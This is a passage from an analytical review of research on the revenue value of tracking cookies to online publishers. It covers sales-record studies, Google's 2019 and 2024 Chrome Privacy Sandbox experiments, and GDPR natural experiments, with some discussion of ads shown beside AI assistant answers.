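The adjusted losses are all below 20% when researchers compare ads from the same advertiser, and all above 20% when they don't. Differences between publishers must also affect the losses, because Laub and colleagues' 18% is more than twice the media company's 8%, and both figures come from same-advertiser comparisons.

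The 2023 figures come from a second study, of 218 million ads in 10,526 mobile apps. That study didn't account for the advertiser, so its European result of 23% is more fairly compared with Laub and colleagues' 42%, or with the 48% they got when they analyzed the 2016 data publisher by publisher, as in the app study. They instead present it as confirmation of their 18%. On the fairer comparison, the European loss was much smaller in the app data than the web data. The two samples cover different kinds of ads, so this isn't evidence that tracking has lost value over time.

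### The industry's objections to the 4%

*Does Behavioral Targeting Make Publishers More Money?*, by Paul Bannister, an executive at the ad company CafeMedia, is the fullest industry response. Bannister argued that a publisher can't easily see other companies' cookies, so the study had probably recorded the publisher's own. A first-party cookie shows only that someone has visited the site before, and its absence would do little to stop behavioral targeting.

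Marotta and colleagues' paper describes the cookie as one that the ad exchange sets and uses to follow people across sites. When the cookie was missing, so was all information about the user's interests. This fits a third-party cookie much better than a first-party one. But the paper also notes that Safari blocked third-party cookies by default, yet its table shows a cookie on 84% of Safari ads. If some of those cookies were no use to advertisers, the study would understate the premium.

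Bannister also objected that the data were three years old and that the paper left out how the company set minimum prices and counted unsold ads. The age of the data can't explain the low result, because Laub and colleagues found a much larger loss in data from a month earlier. The objections about minimum prices and unsold ads are more serious, for the reason given above.

Ravichandran and Korula, whose own experiment at Google found a 52% loss, pointed out that the 4% came from a single publisher and that the study controlled for things that cookies may themselves affect. These include the advertiser's identity and, if the company or its exchange demanded more for users it could recognize, the minimum price. The statistical point is correct, though Google has an obvious interest in showing that cookies are valuable. Ravichandran and Korula said in 2019 that they were discussing the difference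 with Marotta and colleagues, whose paper warns that its result may not hold for other kinds of publisher.

The 4% is therefore probably too low even for the company it describes, and a poor guide to general news sites. The 52% comes from many more publishers but very unusual users. For ordinary websites in 2016, a more reasonable estimate from these records is a loss of 18% to 42% per ad.

### Hidden differences and missing advertisers

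Untracked users may differ from tracked users in some way that nobody measured, and sales records can't be used to rule this out. Laub and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because advertisers can base their bids only on what they know. If the researcher sees everything the advertiser saw, a hidden trait can't have affected the price. Their data provider assured them that they had all the information advertisers saw. This is a good argument, but advertisers also learn from results. If people who block cookies rarely click, bidding software can lower its bids for the whole group, even if no data explains why they rarely click. The researcher would then attribute the lower prices to missing data, when the cause is really a difference between people.

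More elaborate statistics do not solve this problem. Laub and colleagues estimated a loss of 19.8% with augmented weighting and 18.3% with ordinary regression, and Marotta and colleagues' result hardly changed when they used machine learning to estimate the weights. This agreement shows that the results don't depend on the form of the model, but all these methods use much the same variables, so they could all be biased by something relevant that the records leave out.

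The records also cannot show what advertisers would do if nobody could be tracked. Laub and colleagues nevertheless multiply the losses they found by the share of ads that carry tracking, which gives a market-wide loss of 11% to 16%. They apply this to $585 billion of digital ad spending worldwide and get a loss of $64 billion to $94 billion a year. This estimate is not credible, because they assume that advertisers would not adjust and appear to extend results from display ads to search and social media, which the study did not cover.

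The revenue difference between tracked and untracked ads also varied widely by publisher. In the web data, the raw loss was 71% for sports sites and 3% for games sites, while dating sites earned 20% more from users they couldn't track. More than 90% of publishers earned more per ad with tracking. After adjustment, large publishers lost 26% and small ones 13%, although the ad industry has warned that restrictions would hurt small publishers most.

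### What the identifier adds, and what the history adds

Laub and colleagues also tried to estimate the separate value of three uses of a cookie: recognizing a user, looking up the user's browsing history and counting repeat showings. In their model, an ad with no tracking data sells for 53.6 cents per thousand showings. Making an identifier available raises the price by 20.1 cents, and adding the user's browsing history raises it by only another 0.2 cents. Information about how recently or how often the user had seen the ad lowered the average price, because advertisers paid most for the first showing.

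Laub and colleagues' result suggests that a general list of someone's interests adds little once an advertiser can recognize the person. Marotta and colleagues' preliminary findings point in a similar direction: a cookie with some information earned more than one with very little, but beyond a certain point additional information added nothing. Laub and colleagues go too far, however, in concluding that publishers gain mainly from measurement and that regulators could restrict browsing histories at little cost while leaving identifiers in place. They measured history as the number of visits to 13 categories of site, as the exchange recorded them. A shop that wants to find people who abandoned a shopping basket uses its own record of them and needs only the identifier to recognize them elsewhere, so the value of that record counts as part of the 20.1 cents.

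## Randomized experiments that switched off tracking cookies

Researchers who work from sales records can't be sure that people without cookies are as valuable to advertisers as everyone else. A company that runs the ad software or the browser can avoid this problem by switching off cookies for randomly chosen users. Apart from chance, the two groups then differ only in whether their cookies are on. Comparing each group's total revenue also accounts for revenue lost when ad space goes unsold or advertisers stay away. Google has run two such experiments, one in 2019 through the software that publishers use to sell ads and one in 2024 through its browser, Chrome.

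### The 2019 experiment

For 96 days between May and August 2019, Ravichandran and Korula switched off tracking cookies for a small fraction of users in Google Ad Manager, which many large publishers use to sell ad space. These users saw ads chosen without a record of their past activity, and everyone else saw ads as usual. Among the 500 publishers that earned the most from automated sales through the system, revenue from the users without cookies was 52% lower on average, a tracking premium of 108%. The median publisher lost 64%, a premium of 178%.

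Most of the 500 publishers lost at least half their revenue from these users, some lost more than three quarters, and a handful lost less than 10%. Seven appeared to gain slightly, which Ravichandran and Korula attribute to noise. News publishers lost 62% on average, a premium of 163%. Their average loss was larger than the average for all publishers, but their median loss of 60% was slightly smaller than the overall median, so this is weak evidence that news publishers lose more than others.

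People without cookies closed ads 21% more often. The number who gave lack of interest as the reason also rose by 21%, while the number who said they had seen the ad too many times rose by 29%. Part of the loss may therefore have come from showing people the same ad too often.

Ravichandran and Korula warned that they had measured only first-order effects. They wrote that if every user lost cookies, advertisers might get less for their money and spend less, which would increase publishers' losses. They didn't mention the opposite possibility, that advertisers had moved money to users who still had cookies and would move some of it back under a general ban.

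### How the Chrome trial worked

Google's plan at the time was to replace third-party cookies with a set of tools called Privacy Sandbox. Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, describe the idea as moving the work of profiling people, choosing ads and reporting results from ad companies' servers into the user's own browser. The 2024 trial tested three of the tools:

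- **Topics** sorts the sites a person visits into 469 categories, such as cats or hockey. Each week the browser picks the person's five main topics and one random one, and it tells ad companies up to three topics at a time.
- **Protected Audience** replaces retargeting, which means showing people ads for things they have already looked at. A shoe shop asks the browser to remember that someone looked at its shoes. On a later page the browser runs an auction itself and picks the ad, so the shop doesn't learn which other sites the person visits.
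- **Attribution Reporting** matches ads with later purchases inside the browser, then sends the advertiser reports that are limited in detail and contain random errors.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) worried that removing cookies would harm competition in online advertising. In 2022 Google promised the CMA that it would test the replacements first. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) describes the trial, in which Chrome randomly assigned browsers to four groups.

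| Group | Share of Chrome traffic | Third-party cookies | Privacy Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 1% | on | for measurement only |
| Label only | 7.5% | on, but testers were to ignore them | on |
| Sandbox | 0.75% | off | on |
| Cookieless | 0.25% | off | off |

Larger groups would have given more precise results, but Google feared that they would break some websites and impose costs on others. According to Johnson's 2025 slides, *The Economics of PEAT*, 1% of Chrome's users is about 30 million people. That is plenty for measuring ad prices, but purchases are rare, so it can be too few for measuring them, especially for a company that handles a small part of the market.

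The label-only group was larger because it was less disruptive, but it has a serious flaw. Companies that agreed to ignore cookies in this group still bid against others that used them, so they would have lost more auctions than if nobody had cookies. The CMA gave most weight to results from browsers whose cookies were off.

### What publishers lost without any replacement

The cookieless group gives the cleanest measure of what cookies earn. Google (2024) reported that publishers earned 34% less automated ad revenue from this group than from the status quo group on Ad Manager, and 21% less on AdSense, its simpler service for placing ads on websites. Equivalently, the status quo group brought in 52% more than the cookieless group on Ad Manager and 27% more on AdSense. These figures exclude deals in which the buyer commits to a fixed volume of ads in advance.

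Google presented the 2024 results as progress since 2019, when the loss was 52%. With Privacy Sandbox switched on, the loss on Ad Manager was 20%. But the loss was 34% in the group without Privacy Sandbox, so the new tools can't have caused the drop from 52% to 34%, which is more than half of the improvement. One likely reason for that drop is that every group in 2024 kept publishers' first-party data and other substitutes for cookies, whereas the 2019 experiment switched off personalized ads altogether. The 2019 experiment also covered only the largest publishers.

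Three economists at Boston University, Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi (2025), made an independent estimate in *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* They used data from Raptive, which manages advertising for more than 5,000 sites, many of them about food, home and family life. Across more than 200 million ads, revenue was 29.1% lower in the group without cookies. According to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*, the version published in the journal *PNAS* in May 2026 found that removing cookies cut revenue by about 35%, and by about 66% in the European Union.

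The journalist Stronach, in *Study*, reports both figures and the difference between them. The 29.1% compares the cookieless group with the whole status quo group, including people in it who had no cookies anyway. The 35.3% is the loss on ads that did have them. The two fit together if about three quarters of the status quo ads carried a cookie. A loss of 35.3% is a premium of 55%, and by the formula for a site that tracks only some of its readers,

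0.75 × 0.55 / (1 + 0.75 × 0.55) = 29%.

That share is plausible. AdExchanger's *No Shade, But Does Anyone Still Care About The Privacy Sandbox?* reports that 19% of American users in the Raptive data, and about 43% of European ones, had already opted out of cookies. So 35% is the better estimate of a cookie's value to an ad that has one, and 29% is the better estimate of what a site like Raptive's would lose across all its Chrome readers.

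The European figure is harder to interpret. A 66% loss from removing cookies is equivalent to a 194% premium for tracking, far above anything in the American results or in most of the sales records. One possible reason is that tracked users are scarce in Europe. If nearly half of Europeans refuse cookies, advertisers who insist on tracking compete for the rest and drive up their price. In that case, the 66% would be right for a single publisher that lost cookies, but it would be a poor guide to the effect of a ban, because advertisers would no longer have any tracked users to compete for.

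These results are closer to the 42% loss that Laub and colleagues found in European sales records than to the 18% they found when comparing ads from the same advertiser. That makes sense, since a randomized experiment also captures the loss when advertisers who buy only tracked ads leave.

### What Privacy Sandbox recovered

The CMA collected test results from Google and 23 other businesses. Ten of the others reported publishers' revenue per ad with cookies off and Privacy Sandbox on, and all ten found a loss compared with the status quo. The median loss was 30%, with losses ranging from about 20% to about 50%. Google reported losses per ad of 27% on Ad Manager and 15% on AdSense, both below that median.

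The regulator's 30% doesn't independently confirm the 29.1%, because Gu, Johnson, Kobayashi and Raptive were all among the testers. The 30% is also the loss with the Privacy Sandbox replacement tools on, whereas the 29.1% is the loss without them. The two figures are close because the tools did so little. In the Raptive data, the loss with the tools was 27.9%, so Gu and colleagues conclude that they recovered only 4.2% of the lost revenue.

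Google's totals show that Ad Manager revenue fell 20% with the tools and 34% without them, which means the tools recovered about 40% of the loss. The CMA puts the recovery per ad at around 11%. The totals look better because Ad Manager showed about 8% more ads in the Sandbox group than in the status quo group. Competing sellers probably weren't ready to use the new tools. Earning 27% less per ad on 8% more ads gives a total loss of 21%, which matches Google's figure to within a rounding error. Google's totals count only ads sold through Google, so a publisher that also sells through Google's rivals would have lost part of that gain on its sales through them.

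Gu and colleagues also found an 11% recovery at first. In Johnson's slides, the average ad earns 100 in the status quo group, 71.76 in the cookieless group and 74.86 in the Sandbox group, so the tools recovered 3.1 of the 28.2 points lost. However, auctions inside the browser were slow, and some ads didn't load before the reader moved on. The Sandbox group had 3.1% fewer ads than expected. Counting those missing ads as earning nothing lowers the Sandbox group to 72.54 and the recovery to 2.8%. The finished paper reports a slightly smaller shortfall, 2.9% of ads, and the 4.2% recovery.

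The recovery in Europe was higher, at about 22%. Johnson told AdExchanger that companies there had more reason to adopt the tools because so many Europeans already refuse cookies. Criteo, a French company that specializes in retargeting, was more pessimistic. It tested the tools with 1,200 publishers and projected that the publishers would lose an average of 60% of their revenue from Chrome, Econsultancy reports. Retargeting depends on cookies more than other advertising does, so the projection is probably a better guide to what publishers earn from companies like Criteo than to their total revenue.

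| Result | Privacy Sandbox | Revenue loss | Tracking premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and Korula, 500 large publishers, 2019 | off | 52% | 108% |
| Ravichandran and Korula, news publishers, 2019 | off | 62% | 163% |
| Google, Ad Manager, 2024 | off | 34% | 52% |
| Google, AdSense, 2024 | off | 21% | 27% |
| Gu and colleagues, all ads | off | 29.1% | 41% |
| Gu and colleagues, ads that had cookies | off | 35.3% | 55% |
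| Gu and colleagues, European Union | off | 66% | 194% |
| CMA, median tester, revenue per ad | on | 30% | 43% |

### Search lost less than YouTube or display ads

Google also ran a test on its own services, the part of the trial most relevant to AI assistants. It had no plans to use Topics or Protected Audience on Google Search or YouTube, so this test changed only how it counted purchases and other conversions. Google used Attribution Reporting in one group of browsers and continued to use third-party cookies in the other. It then trained separate automated bidding software on the data from each group.

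Failing to count some sales lowers revenue because the software bases its bids on recorded sales. Suppose a shoe shop will pay $20 in advertising for each sale, and 100 clicks produce five sales, so each click is worth $1. If the software records only four of those sales, it bids 80 cents, even though the ad still produces five.

The CMA published the revenue losses only as ranges. In the table, "display" means the ads Google places on other companies' sites, which Google tested separately.

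| Measure | Search | YouTube | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns whose conversion counts were off by more than 20% | 15% | 25% | 56% and 66%, on two buying products |
| Revenue loss | 0–10% | 10–20% | 11% and 14%, on two buying platforms |
| Revenue loss where most conversions depended on cookies | 10–20% | 30–40% | not given |

The overall losses are equivalent to premiums of at most 11% for Search and 11% to 25% for YouTube. For advertisers that relied on cookies for most of their counting, the premiums rise to 11% to 25% for Search and 43% to 67% for YouTube.

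It is unclear whether YouTube lost more or less than display, because its loss falls within the range that display businesses reported. The CMA is more confident that Search lost less than display, although at the top of its range Search would have lost almost as much as Google Ads, the display platform with the 11% loss.

Google objected to these comparisons. The display figures come from a test of all three tools together, with different campaigns, and they measure what advertisers spent. The CMA replied that the comparison still fairly showed what each business would have faced, because each test included the tools that business planned to use. The search test covered only one conversion-tracking tool and one type of bidding, and it left out traffic that wasn't ready for the change. Including that traffic would probably have increased the loss.

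Search ads probably need tracking cookies less than video ads do. Someone who clicks on a search ad goes straight to the shop's site, where the shop can recognize the buyer with its own cookie. If someone watches a video ad and visits the shop three days later, there is no click to connect the visit to the ad. The search test counted only conversions that followed a click, while the YouTube test also counted those that followed a view. But even among campaigns that relied on tracking cookies to a similar degree, the counts were more accurate for Search. Google said this might be partly because it used some features of the new tool only for Search.

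Among older technologies, a search query is the closest equivalent to a question asked of an AI assistant. If ads beside an assistant's answers perform like search ads, a company that chose them from the question alone, and couldn't use cookies to see what users later bought, would lose a smaller share of its revenue than most websites did in the trial. The loss might still be worth avoiding, because advertisers that depend on cookies to see what people buy would pay perhaps 10% to 20% less. That gives the company a reason to ask advertisers for their sales records.

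However, the test can't show how much a user's history adds to the price of a search ad, because Google could still use its own first-party data, including any record of past searches, to choose ads in both groups. The test changed only the data linking ads to purchases, and a substitute for that data was available. The 0–10% loss therefore reflects how much more one kind of off-site data is worth than its substitute. The loss would be larger if Google had no way to count purchases. If it couldn't use people's past searches, the loss could be larger or smaller.

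### What happened to advertisers

Google also reported "recovery" for advertisers, but used the term to mean their spending as a percentage of its normal level, rather than the share of the loss that the tools made up. Google's *Results from our display ads experiment with the Privacy Sandbox APIs* (2024) gives a recovery of 89% on Google Ads and 86% on Display & Video 360, its platform for larger buyers. Without the tools, spending would have been about 10 points lower, so the tools made up roughly half of the loss.

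Google's announcement also reported that conversions per dollar stayed at 97% and 95% of normal for campaigns designed to produce conversions. But the CMA reports that conversions per dollar fell 32% across all campaigns on Display & Video 360. Spending on campaigns that relied entirely on retargeting fell by about half on both platforms.

*Privacy-Enhanced versus Traditional Retargeting* (Kobayashi, Johnson and Gu, 2024) provides the most informative result for advertisers. The study, run with a buying platform, covered more than 2,000 advertisers that used retargeting. Without cookies, clicks on the ads fell by 88.3% and conversions that followed a click fell by 89%. But the advertisers' total conversions, from all sources, fell by only 4.4%, which means retargeting had raised them by 4.6%.

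The two results are compatible because retargeting was a small part of these firms' business. The study compared randomly assigned groups that included every visitor to the firms' sites, so the 4.6% is an estimate of the incremental effect across all visitors. Some of them were not retargeted, so the effect on those who saw the ads must be larger. Whether the extra sales were worth the cost of the ads depends on the profit from each sale.

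Privacy Sandbox did much better for these advertisers than for publishers. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it recovered 46.3% of the lost clicks and 43.5% of the lost conversions that followed a click. For each dollar spent, it produced 86.4% as many clicks as ordinary retargeting. The ads worked reasonably well when advertisers could buy them, but few sellers offered space through the new tools. The estimate of its effect on total conversions was too imprecise to be useful.

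### Would a real ban have cost as much?

The trial directly affected about 1% of Chrome's users, while cookies kept working for nearly everyone else. An advertiser that couldn't find its customers in the cookieless group could spend the money on the others. As the fixed-budget example showed, this can create a large price gap between the groups even if publishers as a whole lose nothing. Google told the CMA that its software handled each ad request largely separately and so did little to move money between groups. Some other companies tried to prevent such shifts by spending the same amount on each group. Equal spending hides part of the loss, however, because advertisers facing a real ban could move money out of web ads altogether, for example to search.

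The cookieless group was also limited by its size. At 0.25% of Chrome traffic, it was about as small as the group of Americans who had opted out of behavioral ads in Johnson, Shriver and Du's study, and advertisers could likewise ignore it without losing much money. A company facing the loss of cookies everywhere would have more reason to improve its contextual ads or ask readers to log in. One publisher in the trial tested other ways to recognize its readers, which reduced its revenue loss by 9 percentage points in the median region.

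Low adoption affects the results for Privacy Sandbox even more. As Johnson told AdExchanger, if nobody uses the tools, the Sandbox group will do no better than the cookieless one. The 4% recovery is therefore a fair measure of the tools in mid-2024, but it is probably too low for a world without cookies, where far more companies would have had to use them. Wider use might not have fixed the slow loading, and the CMA warned that it could have slowed loading further. The 29.1% loss without either cookies or the tools doesn't depend on adoption.

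Other flaws made the losses look too small. Some sellers recognized readers by other means and passed the information on to bidders as if it came from a cookie. Johnson's slides show that this practice preserved some targeting at first but faded over the following weeks. Companies had also trained their bidding software on years of cookie data, and that training could keep improving bids for a while. The trial lasted only a few months, too short for the training to go out of date or for companies to finish building alternatives.

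A loss of 29% to 35% is a sound estimate for a publisher that loses cookies while its competitors keep them. The loss from a general ban would probably have been smaller, at least while advertisers' budgets stayed the same, but an experiment on so few browsers can't measure it.

Most of the people and companies behind these figures had an interest in what they showed. In 2019, Google had reason to show that blocking cookies was costly, because other browsers were doing it. In 2024, it had reason to show that its replacement for cookies worked. It also gave grants to companies in the trial on condition that they sent their results to the regulator. Gu and colleagues' study was funded by the Center for Industry Self-Regulation, an American foundation that promotes self-regulation by business. Their data came from Raptive, formerly CafeMedia, which employs Paul Bannister, the industry's main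 critic of the 4% estimate. Johnson told Boston University that he leans toward accepting cookies himself. These ties matter less than they would if the researchers had chosen which users to compare, because Chrome assigned the groups at random and Google's own figures for the cookieless group are similar.

### Google keeps the cookies

In July 2024, on the day it published its results, Google said that it would leave third-party cookies on by default in Chrome and let users choose. On April 22, 2025, it also dropped its plan for a new prompt asking them to choose. The *PNAS* paper states that its findings, along with those of other studies, "informed Google's decision to abandon its plan". The regulator published its summary in June 2025, after Google had abandoned the change that the results described.

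Google announced on October 17, 2025 that it would retire most of the Privacy Sandbox tools, including all three that the trial had tested, and scheduled their removal from Chrome for July 2026. Grib and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months and found that companies had begun to abandon the tools well before the announcement. About 75% of the sites still used ordinary third-party cookies. Safari, Firefox and Brave limit these cookies by default, but Chrome users still mostly have to turn the limits on themselves (Beugin, 2026, *Lessons from the Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs*).

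## Natural experiments from European privacy law

Google's trial switched off cookies for about 1% of Chrome's users, too few to change the market. A privacy law covers whole countries at once, so it can show how advertisers respond when many people become harder to track. Five large European countries adopted e-privacy rules between December 2003 and June 2004, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect across the European Union in May 2018. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, in practice usually consent, to process personal data for advertising. These laws were not randomly assigned, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them.

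### Difference-in-differences

Most of them use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that the law covers with the change in a group that it doesn't. Suppose a newspaper earns $2.00 per thousand ads shown to European readers before a law and $1.90 afterwards, a drop of 5%. Over the same weeks, the price of ads shown to its American readers rises 5%, from $3.00 to $3.15, perhaps because of the season. Assuming the European price would also have risen 5% without the law, it would have reached $2.10. The law's estimated effect is therefore a loss of 20 cents out of $2.10, or 9.5%, almost twice the 5% drop in the European price.

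This estimate is right only if European and American prices would have moved in parallel without the law. Researchers can check whether they moved in parallel before the law, but not whether they would have continued to. The estimate also assumes that the law didn't affect American readers, which is doubtful for the GDPR. Some companies applied its rules to customers everywhere, and this hides part of the effect. Advertisers may also have moved money from European readers to American ones. That would raise the American price and make the European loss look too large.

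### The 65% loss under the earlier rules

Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, studied 9,596 banner campaigns that ran in ten countries between 2001 and 2008. For each campaign, a research firm showed the ad to about half of a sample of people in the target group, chosen at random, and showed the rest a placebo, typically an ad for a nonprofit. It then used a pop-up survey to ask everyone how likely they were to buy the product. The e-privacy rules made targeting harder because websites had to tell users about cookies and "web bugs", invisible one-pixel images used to track people from page to page.

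| Share likely to buy | Did not see the ad | Saw the ad | Effect of the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, before the rules | 37.7% | 40.7% | 3.0 points |
| Europe, after the rules | 37.5% | 37.7% | 0.2 points |
| Elsewhere, before | 34.6% | 36.2% | 1.6 points |
| Elsewhere, after | 36.8% | 38.6% | 1.7 points (rounded) |

The effect of ads fell by 2.8 points in Europe and rose by 0.1 points elsewhere, so the difference-in-differences estimate is a loss of 2.9 points, nearly the whole effect. Goldfarb and Tucker prefer a smaller estimate, which compares people within the same campaign and adjusts for age, sex, income and time spent online. By that estimate, European ads lost 1.67 points of a 2.56-point effect, or 65%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, ranging from a loss of about an eighth of the effect to a loss of all of it.

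Goldfarb and Tucker tested whether Europeans had grown tired of banner ads by looking at people who browsed foreign sites. Ads worked as well as before on Europeans who visited sites outside Europe, but less well on non-Europeans who visited European sites. That makes a change in European attitudes an unlikely cause. It doesn't rule out that the campaigns on European sites got worse, because the non-European visitors saw those campaigns too. Only one campaign in the data ran both before and after the change in the law, so the study compares earlier campaigns with different later ones. However, Goldfarb and Tucker found that the features of European campaigns had not changed much relative to those elsewhere.

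News and other general-content sites lost more than travel or parenting sites. Laub and colleagues later found the same pattern in sales records. This pattern supports the idea that the loss of targeting caused at least part of the decline.

The 65% measures a drop in the ads' effect on what people said they intended to buy, not a loss of revenue, and the study had no data on the prices of individual ads. If advertisers paid in exact proportion to that effect, publishers would also have lost 65% of their revenue, equivalent to a tracking premium of 186%. None of the GDPR studies found anything close to this.

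### Fewer people, but easier to measure

The most detailed evidence on bids under the GDPR comes from travel sites. In *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) used records from a company that places ads on the sites of online travel agencies. Someone who searches one agency's site for a flight from New York to Los Angeles may see a rival's ad for the same trip. They compared travel sites for five large European countries with sites for the United States, Canada and Russia from April to July 2018.

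After the law took effect, the company saw about 12.5% fewer cookies, and clicks on its ads fell by 13.5%. People who refused consent never saw its ads. But advertisers' average bid for the remaining people rose by about 12%. These people were also easier to track, since the share of cookies that reappeared four weeks later rose from 6.0% to 6.5%.

Aridor and colleagues think that bids rose mainly because advertisers could measure sales better after the GDPR. Before it, people who cared about privacy often deleted or blocked cookies, so each of their searches looked like it came from a new person. Suppose five people click on an ad and three of them buy, but one of the buyers blocks cookies. The advertiser can connect only two sales to the five clicks, a rate of 40%. If that buyer instead refuses consent and drops out of the data, the advertiser sees two sales from four clicks, a rate of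 50%. Each click then looks 25% more valuable, even though people bought the same things.

Scarcity could also have raised bids, since advertisers had fewer people to compete for. But the number of people fell at once, and advertisers here set their budgets daily, so scarcity should have raised bids quickly. Bids instead rose slowly over several weeks, which fits the measurement explanation better, though Aridor and colleagues say their evidence is not conclusive.

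The effect on total revenue is less clear. A 13.5% fall in clicks combined with a 12% rise in bids would leave revenue about 3% lower. The study's direct estimate was a fall of about 17%, but it was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The results are therefore consistent with no loss, but also with quite a large one.

These travel ads are mostly contextual, because advertisers bid on the route and dates rather than the person's history, although the company does use that history to decide who should see an ad. The higher bids suggest that recognizing a browser is worth money even when the ad depends on a search, because it shows advertisers which clicks lead to sales.

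### Lost sales or lost records?

The GDPR also limits the data researchers need to study its effects. A site may have recorded fewer visitors after May 2018 because some people stopped coming or because some visitors refused to be recorded.

Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, tried to separate the two. They compared part of 2018 with the same period in 2017, using data from 1,084 firms that measure their websites with Adobe's analytics software. Recorded page views and online sales from EU users both fell 12% after the law took effect.

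Recorded sales equal actual sales multiplied by the share that the software records. If *r* is the real loss and *n* is the share lost from the records because people refused consent, then

(1 − r)(1 − n) = 0.88

One equation can't determine both unknowns, so Goldberg and colleagues looked for clues about *n*. Page views and revenue per recorded visit rose after the law, which suggests that less active users had dropped out of the records. *Balancing act*, Goldberg's brief for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), puts refusals at between 0.6% and 11.7%. The equation gives a real loss of about 0.3% at the top of that range, close to the brief's own minimum of 0.4%, and 11.5% at the bottom. The average firm's recorded sales fell by about $9,000 a week, and at least $360 of that was a real loss.

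The real loss is probably above zero. It came disproportionately from visits that began with a display ad or an email, which is the expected pattern if the law made marketing less effective. The GDPR also reduced traffic less from sites in countries with more lenient regulators. But most of the revenue in this study came from shops' sales to customers, so even a precise figure for the real loss would not measure what publishers earn from tracking.

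*The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) estimates that page impressions on news sites were 8% lower 18 months after the law took effect, and that this cost an average site in the sample almost $2.5 million in revenue over that period. The calculation multiplies lost page views by a fixed price, so it leaves out any change in what each ad earned. If the traffic data missed some of the readers who refused consent, part of the 8% drop reflects missing data rather than fewer page views.

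### A few percent at one publisher

Wang, Jiang and Yang directly measured the ad revenue of a large American publisher with readers around the world. Their study, summarized in Fortin's *How GDPR Changed the Game for Display Advertising* (2025), covers 3.7 billion ads the publisher showed. The publisher began complying with the GDPR on April 18, 2018, and they compared its EU users with its other users from five weeks before that date to five weeks after.

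Advertisers paid this publisher by the click. Revenue per click fell by 5.7%, and the share of ads that people clicked on fell by 2.1%. Together, these declines imply that revenue per ad shown fell by about 7.7% (0.943 × 0.979 = 0.923). Before the law, some forecasts had put publishers' losses as high as 17%.

Conversion rates fell by 5.4%, about as much as the price of a click did. Advertisers therefore got roughly the same return on their money as before, and the publisher bore most of the loss. Matching ads to the topic of the page, such as by showing a sports ad on a sports page, offset about 42% of the loss in revenue per click. Travel and financial advertisers, which depend on finding particular kinds of customer, saw larger declines than retailers.

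Wang told Fortin that the small effect doesn't mean the industry overrates personal data. Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues*, also doubt that the result generalizes, because it comes from one publisher, whose consent rate varied little, and because five weeks is too short for advertisers to develop other ways of targeting. They add that many websites did not comply with the consent rules in those early years.

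### Why cookie removal cost so much more

In the Chrome trial, removing cookies cut revenue in the European Union by 66%, more than eight times the fall that Wang and colleagues found. The GDPR had a smaller effect mainly because it let publishers keep tracking users who consented. If a site could track all its users before the law, and prices for those who consent don't change, its overall loss is the share of users who refuse multiplied by the loss on each of their ads.

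| Share who refuse | Total loss if each untracked ad earns 20% less | 35% less | 66% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 12.5% | 2.5% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| 43% | 8.6% | 15.1% | 28.4% |
| 100% | 20% | 35% | 66% |

The 12.5% in the second row is the fall in cookies on the travel sites. If about the same share of users refused tracking at the publisher Wang and colleagues studied, a total revenue loss of a few percent would be consistent with a loss of a third or more on each untracked ad. The GDPR's small effect therefore doesn't show that the tracking premium is small. It is also out of date as a measure of what the law costs publishers, because by 2024 about 43% of European users in the Raptive data had opted out of cookies.

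Enforcement was slow as well. According to SIEPR, many firms assumed users consented until they objected, although the law was meant to require an active choice. Fines for setting cookies without consent were rare until the end of 2020. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver also checked which outside companies received data from 27,000 sites. The number of these companies per site fell sharply when the law took effect but had recovered by the end of 2018. Google's share of this market initially rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, because sites that cut back tended to keep the largest companies.

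Publishers can also choose ads for people who refuse tracking by using what they learn from people who consent. If consenting readers of an article about mortgages often click on ads for home insurance, the publisher can show those ads to everyone who opens the article. This should narrow the gap between tracked and untracked ads, but the GDPR studies contain little direct evidence of it. On the travel sites, people who refused saw no ads from the company. Aridor and colleagues instead found that refusals made the remaining people easier to track.

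Moradi and colleagues argue that recent privacy rules have not meaningfully harmed the supply of free services. That may well be true of the GDPR as websites applied it in its first years, but we can infer much less from it about a law that would stop tracking altogether.

### Publishers that dropped tracking and earned more

In October 2018, Digiday's *GDPR has reduced programmatic revenues for a third of European publishers* reported a survey in which 32% of publishers said the GDPR had hurt their revenue from automated ad sales, 39% said it had not, and 29% were unsure. Some publishers' revenue rose after the law took effect, including that of the sports site GiveMeSport, but its general manager told Digiday he didn't think the law was directly responsible. A run of major sporting events had increased demand for ads matched to the site's content.

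Critics of tracking more often cite NPO, the Dutch public broadcaster. When NPO gave visitors a clear choice about tracking, around 90% refused. In January 2020 its ad seller, Ster, stopped using tracking cookies and began choosing ads by the subject of the page or program. Digital ad revenue was roughly 60% higher than a year earlier in January and more than 75% higher in February.

Ster switched to its own system for selling ads at the same time and cut out intermediaries, so it could keep the fees they used to take. If those fees had been 30% of what advertisers paid, keeping them would raise Ster's revenue by 43% with no change in advertisers' spending. NPO also gave up less than it seems, because most of its visitors had already refused tracking. If a tenth of its ads had used tracking and sold at a 100% premium, giving up cookies would have reduced its revenue by only 9%, a loss that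 growth from any other source could easily have hidden.

A comparison with the previous January can't separate these causes. To separate them, NPO would have needed to keep cookies for a random group of consenting visitors, or at least compare its growth with that of similar Dutch publishers that kept cookies. NPO's experience still shows that a publisher can run a growing ad business without tracking, at least when few visitors accept tracking anyway.

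When the GDPR took effect, *The New York Times* stopped using open exchanges to sell ads shown to European readers, and it soon stopped behavioral targeting in Europe too. It continued to sell ad space directly to advertisers, with ads targeted by subject and location. In early 2019 an executive said its revenue had not suffered and its digital advertising was still growing.

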